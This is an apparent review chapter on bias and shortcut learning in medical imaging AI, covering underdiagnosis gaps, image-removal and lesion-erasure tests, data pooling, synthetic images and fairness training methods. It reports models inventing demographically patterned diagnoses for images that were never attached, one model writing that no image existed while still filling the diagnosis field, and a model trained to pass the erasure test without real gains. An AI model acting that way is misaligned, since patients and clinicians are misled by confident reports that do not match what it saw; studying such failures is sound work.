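
| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 700 |
| Sick patients called healthy | 60 (30%) | 105 (15%) |
| Healthy patients called healthy | 720 of 800 | 210 of 300 |
| Share of "healthy" results that are wrong | 60 of 780 (8%) | 105 of 315 (33%) |

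The model misses disease twice as often in younger patients, yet a "healthy" result is much more reliable for them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal in their real data. Their models' "healthy" results were more reliable for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones.

#### Matching the cases

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five open models with yes-or-no questions about NIH images, using a set in which every group had the same mix of findings. The set had 72 images for each combination of sex, age band (three), finding (seven) and answer (present or absent), 6,048 in all. After correction for the number of comparisons, there was no significant gap by sex or age. The test was large enough to detect gaps of about 5 points, so smaller ones could remain. It did not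 cover race, which the NIH data does not record, and it did not match the severity of disease.

HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed no gap in detection between patient groups because they missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax. On the same images, MedGemma-4B detected 38% of cases and Lingshu-7B detected 67%. A fairness test should therefore always report the miss rates along with the difference between groups.

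Image quality and the wording of the question did not explain the failure. In SIIM, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, the two models also missed all 432 cases, including the 144 largest. SIIM's images come from the same hospital as the NIH data, although Kale and Bajwa describe it as independent, so this confirms the result with better labels but not at another hospital. A simple classifier using the models' internal signals could predict pneumothorax in the SIIM images with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The models had therefore picked up some information about the disease, but they still answered "no" and went on to describe healthy lungs in fluent detail. A larger version of one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, detected only 4% of the NIH cases.

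#### Changing only the description of the patient

Researchers can also remove case mix by keeping the image the same and changing the text. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) took 286 published teaching cases and wrote eight versions of each patient's history, one for each combination of sex (male or female) and race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white). GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025, gave a diagnosis for each version.

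Horiuchi and colleagues' results provide almost no evidence of bias, although they conclude that the models are biased. They base this conclusion on statistically significant differences in 10 of 216 comparisons between races and 4 of 72 between sexes, but they did not correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 11 and 4. GPT-5's accuracy with images ranged only from 48.3% to 51.4% across all versions of the cases and prompts.

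All the significant differences disappeared when the prompt asked the models to think step by step, and Horiuchi and colleagues suggest that this may reduce bias. If there was little bias in the first place, the differences may also have disappeared by chance. Chance findings tend to occur together in these tests because each group's answers are used in several comparisons.

### Testing without the image

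The last step in the protocol matters most for models that answer in words, because they can use the question and their general medical knowledge as well as the image. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by asking 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then repeating them with the X-ray removed or replaced. In one version, the replacement was an X-ray for which the answer should have been the opposite. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for the 1,976 questions that cannot be answered without the image. Always giving the same answer would score 50%.

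| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed | Correct answers that changed with the opposite X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text, question only | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 15.0% |

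A language model that never received an image outscored two systems that did. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. When an X-ray was replaced with one that should have reversed the answer, even the better systems left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

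The choice of questions can greatly inflate a score. In one block of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. The text-only model scored 91.8% on this block, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B. Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern on CheXpert. Anyone publishing a benchmark score should therefore also report the score of a model that sees only the questions, and the score for always answering "yes" or always "no".

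#### Diagnoses of images that do not exist

A model may also receive no image by accident, for example if a hospital's software fails to attach the scan to a request. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) simulated this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt falsely stated that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis in a fixed format. Most prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race.

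The invented diagnoses depended on who the patient was. Asked about a chest X-ray that did not exist, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 answers each for a 32-year-old Black man and a 32-year-old Black woman. For a white man of the same age, its most common answer was pneumothorax, in 54 of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in most situations, but in 94 of 100 answers it told a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole" that he had melanoma. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", it refused every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused.

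These guesses partly reflect real differences in disease rates. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States, and melanoma is more common among older white men. Vohra points out that the test cannot distinguish a reasonable estimate of prevalence from a stereotype, but the model should not have given a diagnosis in either case.

In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude wrote in the explanation that there was no image but still put a disease in the diagnosis field. Software that reads only that field would pass the diagnosis on, and the hospital might not notice that the image was missing. A simple safeguard is for the software to check that the image has arrived before it sends the request, rather than rely on the model to report a missing image.

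### Erasing the lesion

A model could pass a test that removes the whole image by detecting that the image is missing, yet still make little use of the lesion when there is one. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models by erasing only the lesion. They used an image-editing program to replace each lesion with plausible tissue, so that a polyp in the bowel, for example, became ordinary bowel wall. For comparison, they edited an area of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion in place. They then asked the same question about each version, such as whether the image shows a polyp.

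| Model | Correct when a lesion is present | Finding reported, unedited image without a lesion | Finding reported, lesion erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 16.7% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 84.9% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 23.3% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 23.6% | 53.9% |
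| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 27.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 30.9% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 27.8% | 61.6% |

The nine models' scores differed by less than 6 points on images with a lesion, but by about 20 points on images with the lesion erased. None of the models reported a finding when the image was plain grey, so a blank-image test alone would not have revealed the problem. Their answers on the erased images must have come from something in the picture, which could be the surrounding tissue, an instrument, traces of the editing or a remnant of the lesion.

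The last possibility is serious, because a radiologist and a gastroenterologist who didn't know which images had been edited judged that the finding was still present in 16 of 36 erased images. For the radiologist, it was 13 of 29 (interval 26% to 64%). Gurram and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept the erasures only if specialists almost never still saw the finding, and the images did not meet that standard. The figures in the last column therefore overstate how often the models reported something that wasn't there.

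On the 20 images that the specialists accepted, however, the nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time on average (interval 31.7% to 56.1%). The sample is small and more radiologists are still reading the images, but this is well above the models' rate on most unedited images without a lesion. It suggests that a correct "yes" on an ordinary benchmark often depends partly on the setting in which lesions usually appear.

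Gurram and colleagues also trained their own small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in the same way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and was still correct on 84.9% of images with a lesion. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images. Both images in a pair came from the same patient, but only one showed a polyp. The model did no better on these pairs than the model they had started from, so training had taught it to pass the erased-lesion test without making it better at telling real images apart.

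## Adding, rebalancing and generating training data

When tests show that a model misses disease in some groups or at some hospitals, its developers can change the training data, the training method or both. With a fixed budget, they have four main ways to change the data.

| Option | What it needs | What it can repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect from missing groups | Recruitment or an archive search, permission, expert labels | Too few examples of certain patients or diseases | The new patients may all come from one clinic with one machine |
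| Add another hospital's data | A sharing agreement and compatible labels | A narrow range of scanners, patients and disease stages | The model may learn to link hospital with disease |
| Train across hospitals without moving images | Computers and technical staff at every site | The same gaps as pooling, where hospitals can't share images | The same link, in data that nobody can inspect as a whole |
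| Generate images | A generator and real images to train it | Uneven numbers of patients per group | The generator can't supply what it never saw |

### Collecting the missing patients

Even a small collection can help if it covers underrepresented patients. Further training on DDI's 656 photographs, for example, improved models' performance on dark skin. An audit such as the SkinMap atlas can indicate which patients to collect images from first.

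Collecting more cases takes more work when the disease is rare. If 0.3% of a clinic's X-rays show a pneumothorax, finding 200 cases among consecutive patients would take about 67,000 X-rays. Searching old reports takes much less work, but it misses every case that the radiologist overlooked, and overlooked cases may be more common in one patient group than another.

Economic, legal and ethical constraints often make it unrealistic to build large, balanced datasets with expert annotations, according to de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Foundation models for radiology*, sets out the views of a network of five EU-funded imaging projects.

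### Why a second hospital can make a model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often pooling datasets makes a model worse, using four chest X-ray datasets (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest). For each of nine labels, they trained one network on a single dataset and another on that dataset plus a second one, then tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals. They divided these patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and scored each network by its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

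Adding images from the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 combinations (43%). That is a high failure rate given that the added images came from the same hospital as the outside test patients, which should have made them more likely to help.

The cause appears to be the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, in which a network infers the diagnosis from marks that identify the hospital. In CheXpert and PadChest combined, a film that looks like Stanford's is 30 times as likely to show a pneumothorax as one that looks like Alicante's. A network that uses this difference will do better on sick patients at Stanford and healthy ones in Alicante, but worse on healthy patients at Stanford and sick ones in Alicante.

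Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 harmful combinations. The source of an image is also easy to recognise, since a network could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest ones with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8 by 8 pixels.

Extra data nearly always helped the networks diagnose an enlarged heart but often made them worse at diagnosing pneumonia, which is harder to see. Some of the loss may also come from the cut-off score for diagnosing a disease. The median accuracy in the worst group was only 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, so the networks probably gave many sick patients scores below the cut-off. Adding data from a hospital where the disease is rare would lower those scores further, and resetting the cut-off might recover part of the loss.

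One remedy is to equalise the disease rates by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate, but this can remove most of a dataset. To match the 4.19% pneumothorax rate in MIMIC-CXR, a developer would have to cut PadChest from 100,000 images to about 7,400. Balancing beat plain pooling in 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but only 33 of the balanced models also beat the single-hospital model. In 26 of the 61 combinations where pooling had helped, balancing did worse than plain pooling, probably because it discarded useful data.

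Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested a more extreme mixture. They started with 5,997 breast screening exams from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of them suspicious. A simple classifier on a frozen mammography encoder had an AUC of 0.737 on held-out exams. When they added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection, a collection of scanned films, or both, the AUC on the same test exams fell to between 0.620 and 0.644, although all the images had been processed identically. A separate classifier could identify an exam's source almost perfectly.

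This design made a shortcut almost inevitable, because every healthy exam came from Newfoundland and Labrador. There were also more than a thousand outside cases and only about 100 local ones, so probably only one or two of the 20 abnormal cases in each training batch were local. The size of the drop is uncertain, since a fifth of the exams would include only about 30 suspicious ones. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to buy a collection of cancers and add it to a screening dataset. A team should get healthy patients from the same source as the sick ones, at a similar disease rate if possible, and compare errors in all four groups before and after adding the new data.

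### Pooling English and Spanish reports

Image-text models can learn another shortcut when hospitals write reports in different languages. If half of a training batch comes from Boston with English reports and half from Alicante with Spanish ones, an image encoder that recognises an Alicante film can rule out every English report without using any information about the lungs.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained *Med-UniC* on about 220,000 English image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR and 160,000 Spanish pairs from PadChest. They started with an English radiology text encoder, added Spanish words to its vocabulary and trained it to fill in missing words in reports in both languages. Its embeddings still formed separate English and Spanish clusters, even though many of the reports were similar in content.

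They therefore added a loss that works on the text alone. The program encodes each report twice, switching off random parts of the network each time, to get two slightly different embeddings. Across the batch, it calculates the correlation Cⱼₖ between number j in the first embedding and number k in the second. Leaving out a scaling factor, the main part of the loss is:

loss = Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ Cⱼₖ²

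The first term is small when each number stays the same in both versions. The second is small when different numbers carry different information, and it has a low weight (λ = 0.0051). If many of the numbers mainly encoded the language, they would correlate with one another and raise the loss. A companion term applies the same formula to whole reports. With the same low weight, it pushes the similarity between different reports towards zero, even when they describe the same condition.

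Wan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on ten datasets, and the English and Spanish clusters merged. But each language in their training data came from only one hospital, so the original clusters may partly reflect differences in patients and reporting habits between Boston and Alicante. Their Spanish zero-shot test also used PadChest, the source of the Spanish training data. A test at another Spanish-speaking hospital would show whether the benefit comes from the language or from training on Alicante's data. Mehda and colleagues add that the method covers only these two languages.

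### Training without moving the images

Hospitals that can't share images can use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated weights, but no images, to a central server. In the usual version, the server averages them:

w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from hospital k, nₖ is the number of images at that hospital and n is the total across all hospitals. The server sends the average back to the hospitals, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

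Suleman and colleagues cite a study of 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions, in which jointly trained models beat single-site models on external data. In *FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark for fairness between patient groups, using only two of three sites left overall accuracy about the same but slightly affected results for patient groups. Including every site was therefore still better.

Federated learning does not remove the hospital shortcut. If every hospital sends an update after each training step, averaging the updates gives the same result as one step on pooled data, so the model can learn the same link between hospital and disease. The data is also harder to check, because nobody can search all the images for duplicates or read a sample of every hospital's labels.

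When contrastive training compares each X-ray only with reports from its own hospital, recognising the hospital or the language no longer helps the model match them. But batches from one hospital also contain more near-duplicate reports, which the loss wrongly treats as mismatches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Overcoming Heterogeneous Data in Federated Medical Vision-Language Pre-training*, also name the scarcity of medical data as an obstacle to this kind of training.

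### Generating images of chosen patients

The newest option is to create images for the groups that are missing. Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture. During training, the program takes a real image x₀, mixes it with random noise ε and asks a network to predict the noise:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

loss = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, prompt)‖²

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so the image gradually disappears. The network's prediction, ε̂, also depends on a text prompt such as "65 year old Black female. Large right pleural effusion." To create an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

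To make the image follow the prompt more closely, the program predicts the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + g × [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

A higher g usually produces more typical and less varied images. That is a drawback if the missing cases are unusual, such as thin layers of fluid.

In an influential early study, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) generated images with equal numbers in each patient group, kept the original disease rates, and trained classifiers on real and synthetic images together. For chest X-rays, they trained on CheXpert and tested on 17,723 NIH images. The average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2% relative to the baseline, and the gap between men and women narrowed by 44.6%. On CheXpert, the gap between racial groups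 narrowed by 31.7%.

The gains in other fields are harder to interpret. On pathology slides from a new hospital, synthetic images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% over the baseline, but by only 3.2% over colour changes alone. On skin photographs from Australia, sensitivity for high-risk cancers rose by 63.5% when one sex was very scarce in the training data. The generator had already trained on unlabelled photographs from the outside test populations, so the test was not fully external. Ktena and colleagues do not offer the method as a replacement for collecting representative data.

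#### RoentGen-v2

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues tested this idea on a larger scale. They trained a generator called RoentGen-v2 on about 68,000 MIMIC-CXR images, along with their report summaries and the patients' age, sex and race. They then took reports from the training data and asked the generator for images showing the same findings in men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. A program removed images that didn't match the requested patient, leaving 565,154.

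The study compared a network trained only on real images, one trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images, and one trained first on synthetic images and then on real ones. All three used the same 66,000 real images. The underdiagnosis gap in the table is the difference between the best and worst groups when patients are divided by both sex and age.

| Test data | AUC, real only | AUC, mixture | AUC, synthetic then real | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, synthetic then real |
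|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (original hospital) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 | 61 points | 52 points |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 43 points | 35 points |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 | 35 points | 27 points |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 60 points | 49 points |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 | not measured | not measured |

Pretraining on synthetic images gave the highest AUC on every dataset, and the gain was larger at most of the outside hospitals than at the original one. This is the best evidence so far that generated images can help a model generalise. But the gaps between patient groups remained very large. In PadChest, the model called sick patients healthy 49 percentage points more often in the worst group than in the best. The AUC gap between PadChest groups widened slightly, from 0.295 to 0.315.

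Networks trained only on synthetic images had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps, but their AUC was lower than the two-stage network's on every dataset with a reported score.

The experiment did not compare balanced synthetic images with synthetic images that kept the original mix of patients, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from balancing the groups and how much from having more images. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, using chest CT slices from COVID-19 patients and healthy people. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

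A network trained on 40,000 balanced synthetic slices and then on 585 real ones scored 0.83 on average across groups and 0.52 in the worst group. A network trained on all 58,499 real slices scored 0.78 on average and 0.17 in the worst group. Synthetic slices with the original, uneven mix of patients scored about 0.12 lower than balanced ones. The order of training also mattered, since mixing 500 real slices with the 40,000 synthetic ones worsened performance.

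Two details weaken the case for balancing by age and sex. The generator followed the requested age poorly. A classifier placed its images in the correct one of five age groups only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The balanced set also had equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which may explain some of the gain. The method needed more than 585 real slices, because the generator had learned from another 62,829. All the data came from one collection, so the results don't show what would happen at a new hospital.

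*FairGen* (2026) reports larger improvements in fairness of 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for MRI. These figures combine four measures, including demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of every group even if one group has more disease. A higher score therefore need not mean fewer missed cases.

### When the generator has the same gaps

A generator trained on skewed data can produce more images of a rare group, but those images depend on the few real ones in its training data. RoentGen-v2 was trained on 2,452 real X-rays of Asian patients and 45,102 of white patients. Moroianu and colleagues discarded 58,558 prompts after repeated failures. If they requested equal numbers from each group, about 58,000 of the discarded prompts were for Asian patients. That would mean more than a third of the prompts for Asian patients failed, compared with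 about one in 800 for white patients.

The final dataset still has 97,903 images of Asian patients, 40 times as many as in the real data. But an image passed the check only if a classifier recognised the requested race. This could favour images that exaggerate whatever the classifier associates with Asian patients, and a model trained on them might learn those exaggerations.

The generator also reuses the same reports for every group. If a disease tends to look different in one group, or patients in that group tend to arrive at a later stage, changing a word in the prompt will not produce the missing cases. Errors in the reports also carry over. If Boston's radiologists often called sick patients from one group healthy, the generator would learn to draw sick chests when asked for healthy ones in that group. And because RoentGen-v2 learned only from standing PA films, it can't fill a gap in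 bedside X-rays.

Synthetic images may also help test models on groups with too few real patients. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compared AUC estimates from synthetic patients with estimates from small real test groups of 6 to 47 images. The synthetic estimates had 69% less error when both were checked against a larger set of real images. This result comes from one classifier, and real patients gave better estimates for the larger groups. A hospital could use synthetic patients to decide which groups to investigate, but it would still need real patients for the final test.

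### Giving the model more patient details

Some developers add the patient's age, sex or medical history to the image as input, but adding more details does not always make a model fairer. Mehda and colleagues cite a study of skin, radiology and eye images in which adding every available patient attribute worsened results for some groups. The researchers addressed this by choosing attributes selectively.

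A model given a patient's age may apply the training hospital's disease rate for that age group, which may be wrong at other hospitals. A symptom such as breathlessness may be more reliable because the disease itself can cause it. Developers should record age, sex and race to audit the model, but they should test each attribute before using it as an input.

### Journal articles first, hospital scans second

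A team with little clinical data could start from an encoder trained on journal figures and train it further on local scans. BiomedCLIP's results on pneumonia and MedPMC-CLIP's on Yale's skin photographs give this some indirect support, but neither set of results compares this approach with training on local data alone.

Dai and colleagues trained several encoders further on the same public clinical datasets. PMC-CLIP, first trained on journal figures, had an AUC of 0.725 on chest X-rays, against 0.818 for RAD-DINO, first trained on hospital X-rays. RAD-DINO also did better on ultrasound (0.639 against 0.521) and eye photographs (0.606 against 0.508). Its earlier training on chest X-rays is unlikely to explain those leads, so its different network and training method probably account for part of the difference between the two models. General encoders did better overall than both.

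Local data is useful whatever the starting point. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a chest X-ray system for Thai hospitals, reports that adapting a model to local data had closed much of its performance gap on Thai patients. However, gaps between groups may remain. Mehda and colleagues describe an audit of four chest X-ray image-text models in which further training always raised accuracy, but these gaps stayed the same or widened. They treat this as a strong hypothesis because the evidence comes from a few models and an early report.

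A direct comparison would train the same network twice, once on journal figures and then local scans, and once on local scans alone. It would do this with, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 local scans, test every version at another hospital and report results for each patient group. None of these studies did this. Some encoders trained on journal articles are free to download, so a team can run a small version of the comparison itself. It should still spend most of its budget on local scans and reliable labels, which it needs for testing anyway.

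## Changing the training method to narrow gaps between groups

Ordinary training lowers the average error over all images, so a group that supplies a tenth of the images has little influence on the result. Developers who can't collect more data, or who still find gaps after collecting it, can change the training objective. One approach gives more weight to patients for whom the model performs worse, and another makes it harder for the model to tell groups of patients apart.

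### Resampling, GroupDRO and adversarial removal

Suppose a training set has 900 older patients and 100 younger ones, and the model's average loss is 0.2 for the older patients and 0.6 for the younger ones. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients, which here is 0.24, and the younger patients account for only a quarter of it.

Resampling draws equal numbers of images from each group, so each younger patient's X-ray comes up nine times as often as each older patient's. The average loss becomes 0.4, and the younger patients account for three quarters of it. But the network sees the same 100 X-rays of younger patients repeatedly, and may memorise them.

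GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

minimise over θ: max over g [ (1/n_g) Σ loss(θ, i) for patients i in group g ]

Here θ is the model's weights and n_g is the number of patients in group g. In the example, GroupDRO would try to reduce the younger patients' loss of 0.6. In practice, the program changes its emphasis gradually. It gives each group a weight, multiplies that weight by exp(η × the group's loss) after each step, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If both groups start at 50% and η is 1, the younger patients' weight rises to 60% after one step.

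A group's loss may be high because it has more wrong labels or harder images, rather than because the model neglects it. GroupDRO would then put more weight on errors that training can't fix. A large network can also memorise a small group's training examples. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) states that GroupDRO relies on measures such as penalising large weights and stopping training early to counter this.

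The groups can be clinical as well as demographic. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six image-text models, and all did worse on images without chest drains. Doctors insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, so a model that relies on the drain will miss untreated patients. A developer could make "pneumothorax without a drain" one of the groups.

Adversarial removal tries to hide the patient's group. A second classifier learns to guess the group from the embedding, and the encoder learns to make it fail:

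- The group classifier minimises: group loss
- The encoder and disease classifier minimise: disease loss − λ × group loss

The number λ sets how strongly training pushes the encoder to hide the group. Mengliang Zhang used the same idea to hide which hospital a pathology slide came from. The best-known version, DANN, conflicts with detecting disease when disease rates differ between groups. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have an effusion, an embedding that shows the effusion also helps predict age, so DANN penalises the encoder for showing it. The variant CDANN removes this conflict by comparing only patients with the same disease status.

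### The study of 3,456 models

Yang and colleagues, who also compared prevalence across the six chest X-ray datasets above, ran the largest test of these methods. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR for four tasks (no finding, effusion, pneumothorax and enlarged heart), with four ways of grouping patients (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race). They compared six training methods, including ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, DANN and CDANN. They trained each combination with 12 settings and ran each setting three times, for a total of 3,456 models.

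The methods worked on new patients from Boston. With ordinary training, miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. Resampling narrowed gaps only in some cases.

Besides the calibration conflict for age and race, "no finding" models with smaller gaps in error rates between men and women had larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.73). Fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores. A hospital that uses the model only to flag patients may accept these losses, but one that shows doctors a probability has more reason to worry.

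Models with smaller gaps in Boston often lost that advantage at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston models on the other five datasets and measured how well the size of a model's gap in Boston correlated with its size elsewhere. For gaps between age groups in detecting effusion, the correlation was 0.98. For gaps between groups defined by both sex and race in detecting pneumothorax, it was −0.50, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

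One of their examples is an ordinary network trained on CheXpert to recognise normal X-rays. Among new Stanford patients, it labelled sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the Stanford results.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. They kept the models whose AUC was close to the best and compared eight ways of picking one, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient grouping. Picking the model whose embeddings contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap on the outside datasets.

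The reported p-values, such as 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴, make this look more certain than it is. As in the study of CheXzero, they seem to come from a rank-sum test on 1,000 bootstrap resamples. If so, the model that revealed least had the smaller gap in about 76% of pairs of resamples, and DANN beat ordinary training in about 80%. Another weakness is that Yang and colleagues seem to have chosen a new cut-off for each dataset, which a hospital without labels could not do.

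Hiding the patient's group is also the wrong aim if the attribute matters to the disease. For example, Yang and colleagues say a model for breast cancer should take sex into account to the extent that it truly affects the risk.

### Shortened notes and false mismatches

These networks learned from disease labels. Contrastive training has further problems because it learns from the text, and most research on these problems uses one dataset, Harvard-FairVLMed. It contains images of the back of the eye from 10,000 patients, with clinical notes and a glaucoma diagnosis. According to *Addressing Bias in VLMs for Glaucoma Detection Without Protected Attribute Supervision* (2025), the notes average 147 words, and 77% of the patients are white, 4.0% are Hispanic and 1.7% mainly speak Spanish.

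*Robust Fairness Vision-Language Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that CLIP effectively uses only about 20 of the 77 tokens it accepts. The dataset's creators therefore had GPT-4 shorten the notes. Elhabebe and colleagues reproduce one shortened note, which gives the patient's age, race, ethnicity and sex, states that he has glaucoma, and adds only that the record is accurate and complete.

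If a batch contains several patients with glaucoma, only age, race, ethnicity and sex distinguish this man's note from the others. An image encoder that can detect those details in the image of his eye will match it to his note more easily, so training reinforces that ability. Shortening the notes also creates false mismatches, as when two patients have the same optic nerve damage but GPT-4 mentions it in only one note.

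### FairCLIP's penalty

FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues released in 2024, adds a penalty to the contrastive loss:

loss = contrastive loss + λ Σ_g d(scores of all patients, scores of group g)

A patient's score is the similarity between their image and their own note. The function d measures how far apart two sets of scores are. FairCLIP uses the Sinkhorn distance for d, which is roughly the average amount the scores in one set would have to change to match the other set, with some smoothing.

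Suppose two men in a batch have scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and two women have 0.4 and 0.6. Without the smoothing, the distance between each group's scores and the whole batch's scores is 0.1, so the penalty is λ × 0.2. It falls to zero if men and women have the same scores.

The score measures how well an image matches its note, which is a weakness because hospitals care about missed glaucoma. An image can match its note well because both indicate an older white man, so groups with equal scores can still have different rates of missed glaucoma.

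In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments, and their results did not support Luo and colleagues' claim that FairCLIP improves both accuracy and fairness. They found that the released code calculated the penalty differently from the original paper and used the test patients to select the best model. They selected models on separate validation patients instead, ran each version three times, and wrote new code that followed the original paper. The table shows the average AUC for glaucoma in zero-shot classification.

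| Groups in the penalty | CLIP, further trained without a penalty | FairCLIP, released code | FairCLIP, code matching the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.701 | 0.663 | 0.595 |
| Sex | 0.701 | 0.657 | 0.700 |
| Ethnicity | 0.701 | 0.653 | 0.622 |
| Language | 0.701 | 0.642 | 0.710 |

The penalty reduced the distances, from about 12,000 to about 31 for Black patients, but it did not make the diagnoses fairer or more accurate.

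With the released code, the difference in error rates between language groups nearly halved, from 17 percentage points to 9. But AUC fell for both groups. For English speakers it fell from 0.70 to 0.64, and for Spanish speakers from 0.63 to 0.51, hardly better than guessing. The test set has only about 34 Spanish speakers, so their AUC has a margin of error of about ±0.18, and results also varied widely between runs.

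### Equity-scaled AUC

To catch this kind of result, many of these papers report a score that combines accuracy and fairness. The equity-scaled AUC divides the overall AUC by 1 plus the sum of the differences between the overall AUC and each group's:

equity-scaled AUC = AUC / (1 + Σ_g |AUC − AUC_g|)

Bakker and colleagues print a minus sign in the denominator, but the numbers in their tables fit the plus.

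If a model has an AUC of 0.80 overall, 0.82 for one group and 0.74 for another, the groups differ from the overall AUC by 0.02 and 0.06. The score is the overall AUC divided by one plus the sum of these differences, or 0.80 / 1.08 = 0.74.

The equity-scaled AUC can still reward making the model worse for the better-served group. Suppose the model gets worse for the first group until both groups have an AUC of 0.74. The overall AUC is then about 0.74, and so is the equity-scaled AUC, because the gap is gone. The equity-scaled AUC has barely changed, but the model now misses more disease in the group that makes up most of its patients.

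Whether the score rises or falls depends on the sizes of the groups. Let m be the AUC of the worse-served group, d the gap between the groups, and w the better-served group's share of the patients. If the overall AUC is roughly the weighted average of the two, then:

equity-scaled AUC ≈ (m + w·d) / (1 + d)

The score increases as d shrinks whenever w is smaller than m. In the example, w is 0.75 and m is 0.74, so the score barely changes. If the groups were the same size, the score would start at 0.78 / 1.08 = 0.72 and rise to 0.74 as the better-served group got worse. Men and women each make up about half of most datasets, so when the groups are defined by sex, the score almost always rises as results for the better-served sex get worse.

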